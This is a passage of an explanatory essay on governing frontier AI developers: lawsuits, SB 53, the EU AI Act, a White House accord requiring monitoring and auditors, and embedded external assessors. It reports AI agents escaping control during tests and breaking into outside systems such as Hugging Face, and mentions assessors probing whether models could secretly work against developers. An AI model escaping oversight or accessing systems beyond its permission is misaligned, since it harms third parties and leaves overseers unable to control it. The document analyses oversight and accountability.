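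Critics disagree about whether Amodei's plan goes too far or not far enough. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker. He also expects companies with large legal teams to write the rules meant for them and keep others out. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks slowing down is not enough, and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a halt to development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had a cool reception outside Anthropic.

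A weak law may also do harm by making risky behaviour look respectable. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) gives the example of a facial recognition law that Washington state passed with Microsoft's support. Campaigners had wanted to ban police use of the technology, but the law provided for optional audits. Brennan and colleagues feared that a federal AI law would require some disclosure and then stop states from going further. Amodei's 2026 proposal partly answers that objection. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states mostly free to be stricter and victims still able to sue careless companies.

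The record of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, is a better reason for doubt, because it shows that regulators, like directors, can be too trusting. Amodei took the FAA as a model in June because aircraft must pass its inspections before they fly, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. But the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and after the first crash it let the aircraft keep flying despite its own estimate that more crashes would follow.

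A government agency would also have trouble meeting Tucker's conditions, because the public has no settled view on how much AI risk to accept and the tests are unreliable. The agency could apply limits set by elected politicians and refer the hardest cases back to them. American voters could then punish a bad choice, but people in other countries would still have no say. The companies' own deciders would still choose what to build, how hard to look for problems, and whether to be more careful than the law requires.

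### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation over incidents that included the July break-in at Hugging Face. He doesn't need to own shares or to have suffered a loss, because he is suing on behalf of the people of the state.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it tested its models, and that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during testing and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during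 tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would be trivial:

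80 × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

The penalties could be far larger if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation, as California's Supreme Court did in a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales. But a court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably do more for safety than the penalties.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had worked extensively to understand the problem and would keep working with the attorney general. This work included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has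 ruled on the allegations, and other companies' failures would not show that OpenAI's tests were safe.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages. His office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its staff testify. Because the Foundation is also a defendant, its directors might have to explain what its safety committee knew about the escapes. Boeing shareholders learned in a similar way how little the company's board had discussed safety.

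However, a lawsuit comes after the harm. It can penalise the people responsible and make others more careful, but it would not have helped a committee that had to decide in June whether to stop a test.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who work on serious risks when they report a danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and pass the reports to their directors at least once a quarter. This channel is the part of SB 53 most likely to help a company's own board, because directors don't depend on the chief executive's goodwill to get the information. Reporting only once a quarter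 is slow, though, for a company that releases a new model every few months.

Publishing a framework has less effect if the company writes it for the regulator. Thezvi cites Anthropic's separate document for SB 53, and worries that a determined company could game any written risk report. A law could make gaming harder by requiring the company to disclose the policy its executives actually use.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must tell the European Commission's AI Office about serious incidents, meaning those that lead to harm such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether an AI agent's break-in at another company would count if nobody was hurt and nothing broke. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that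 OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute recommends reading the duty more broadly and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

The AI Act gives regulators much stronger powers than SB 53. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. At the rate of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, its maximum fine would be about:

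3% × $32 billion ≈ $1 billion

That is about a thousand times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. This is close to the power Amodei wants for the American government, but it covers only the European market, so the Commission could not stop a company from testing the same model in San Francisco.

### The White House accord and its auditors

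The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor should test the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

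On 3 December the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the month each should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports the January dates.

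The accord would bring Meta, Google and other companies closer to what careful boards already do, and give their directors information from someone other than the chief executive. But Trump called it only "morally binding". It has no penalties, no agency to supervise it and no detailed rules on what an auditor must test. The law gives financial audits more force. In the United States, a listed company's independent directors hire its auditor, a public body inspects the larger audit firms, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. Under the accord, the company could choose a friendly auditor and keep the report private. At Meta, the directors reading it would also depend on Mark Zuckerberg's votes for their seats.

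### Outside assessors inside the company

Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", which goes further than an occasional audit. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI in September. The four organisations that OpenAI agreed to admit in November each have a different task.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
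| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss |
| Goodfire | How models work internally, to find problems during training |

ITPro reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish what it finds.

The terms are more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors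 can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Outside assessors at OpenAI have gained more freedom to publish since its first trial. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks from 21 July 2026. They gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how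 the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Embedded assessors could make a company's decider more accountable than lawsuits, published frameworks or the accord can alone, because they see evidence before the decision. But they can't stop a release, so they need to report to someone who can, which could be the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI and the board or the trustees at Anthropic. If a public agency received the same report at the same time, executives could not hide an unwelcome finding, and directors could not later claim they hadn't been told.

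The decider would also have to answer the assessors in public. Whenever a developer released a model against an assessor's advice, it could publish a short notice that gave its reasons and named the people who approved the release, leaving out details that would help attackers. Shareholders, trustees or voters would then know whom to question. OpenAI has already agreed that Apollo may tell readers when the company refuses to confirm a finding, so such a notice would be a fairly small step.
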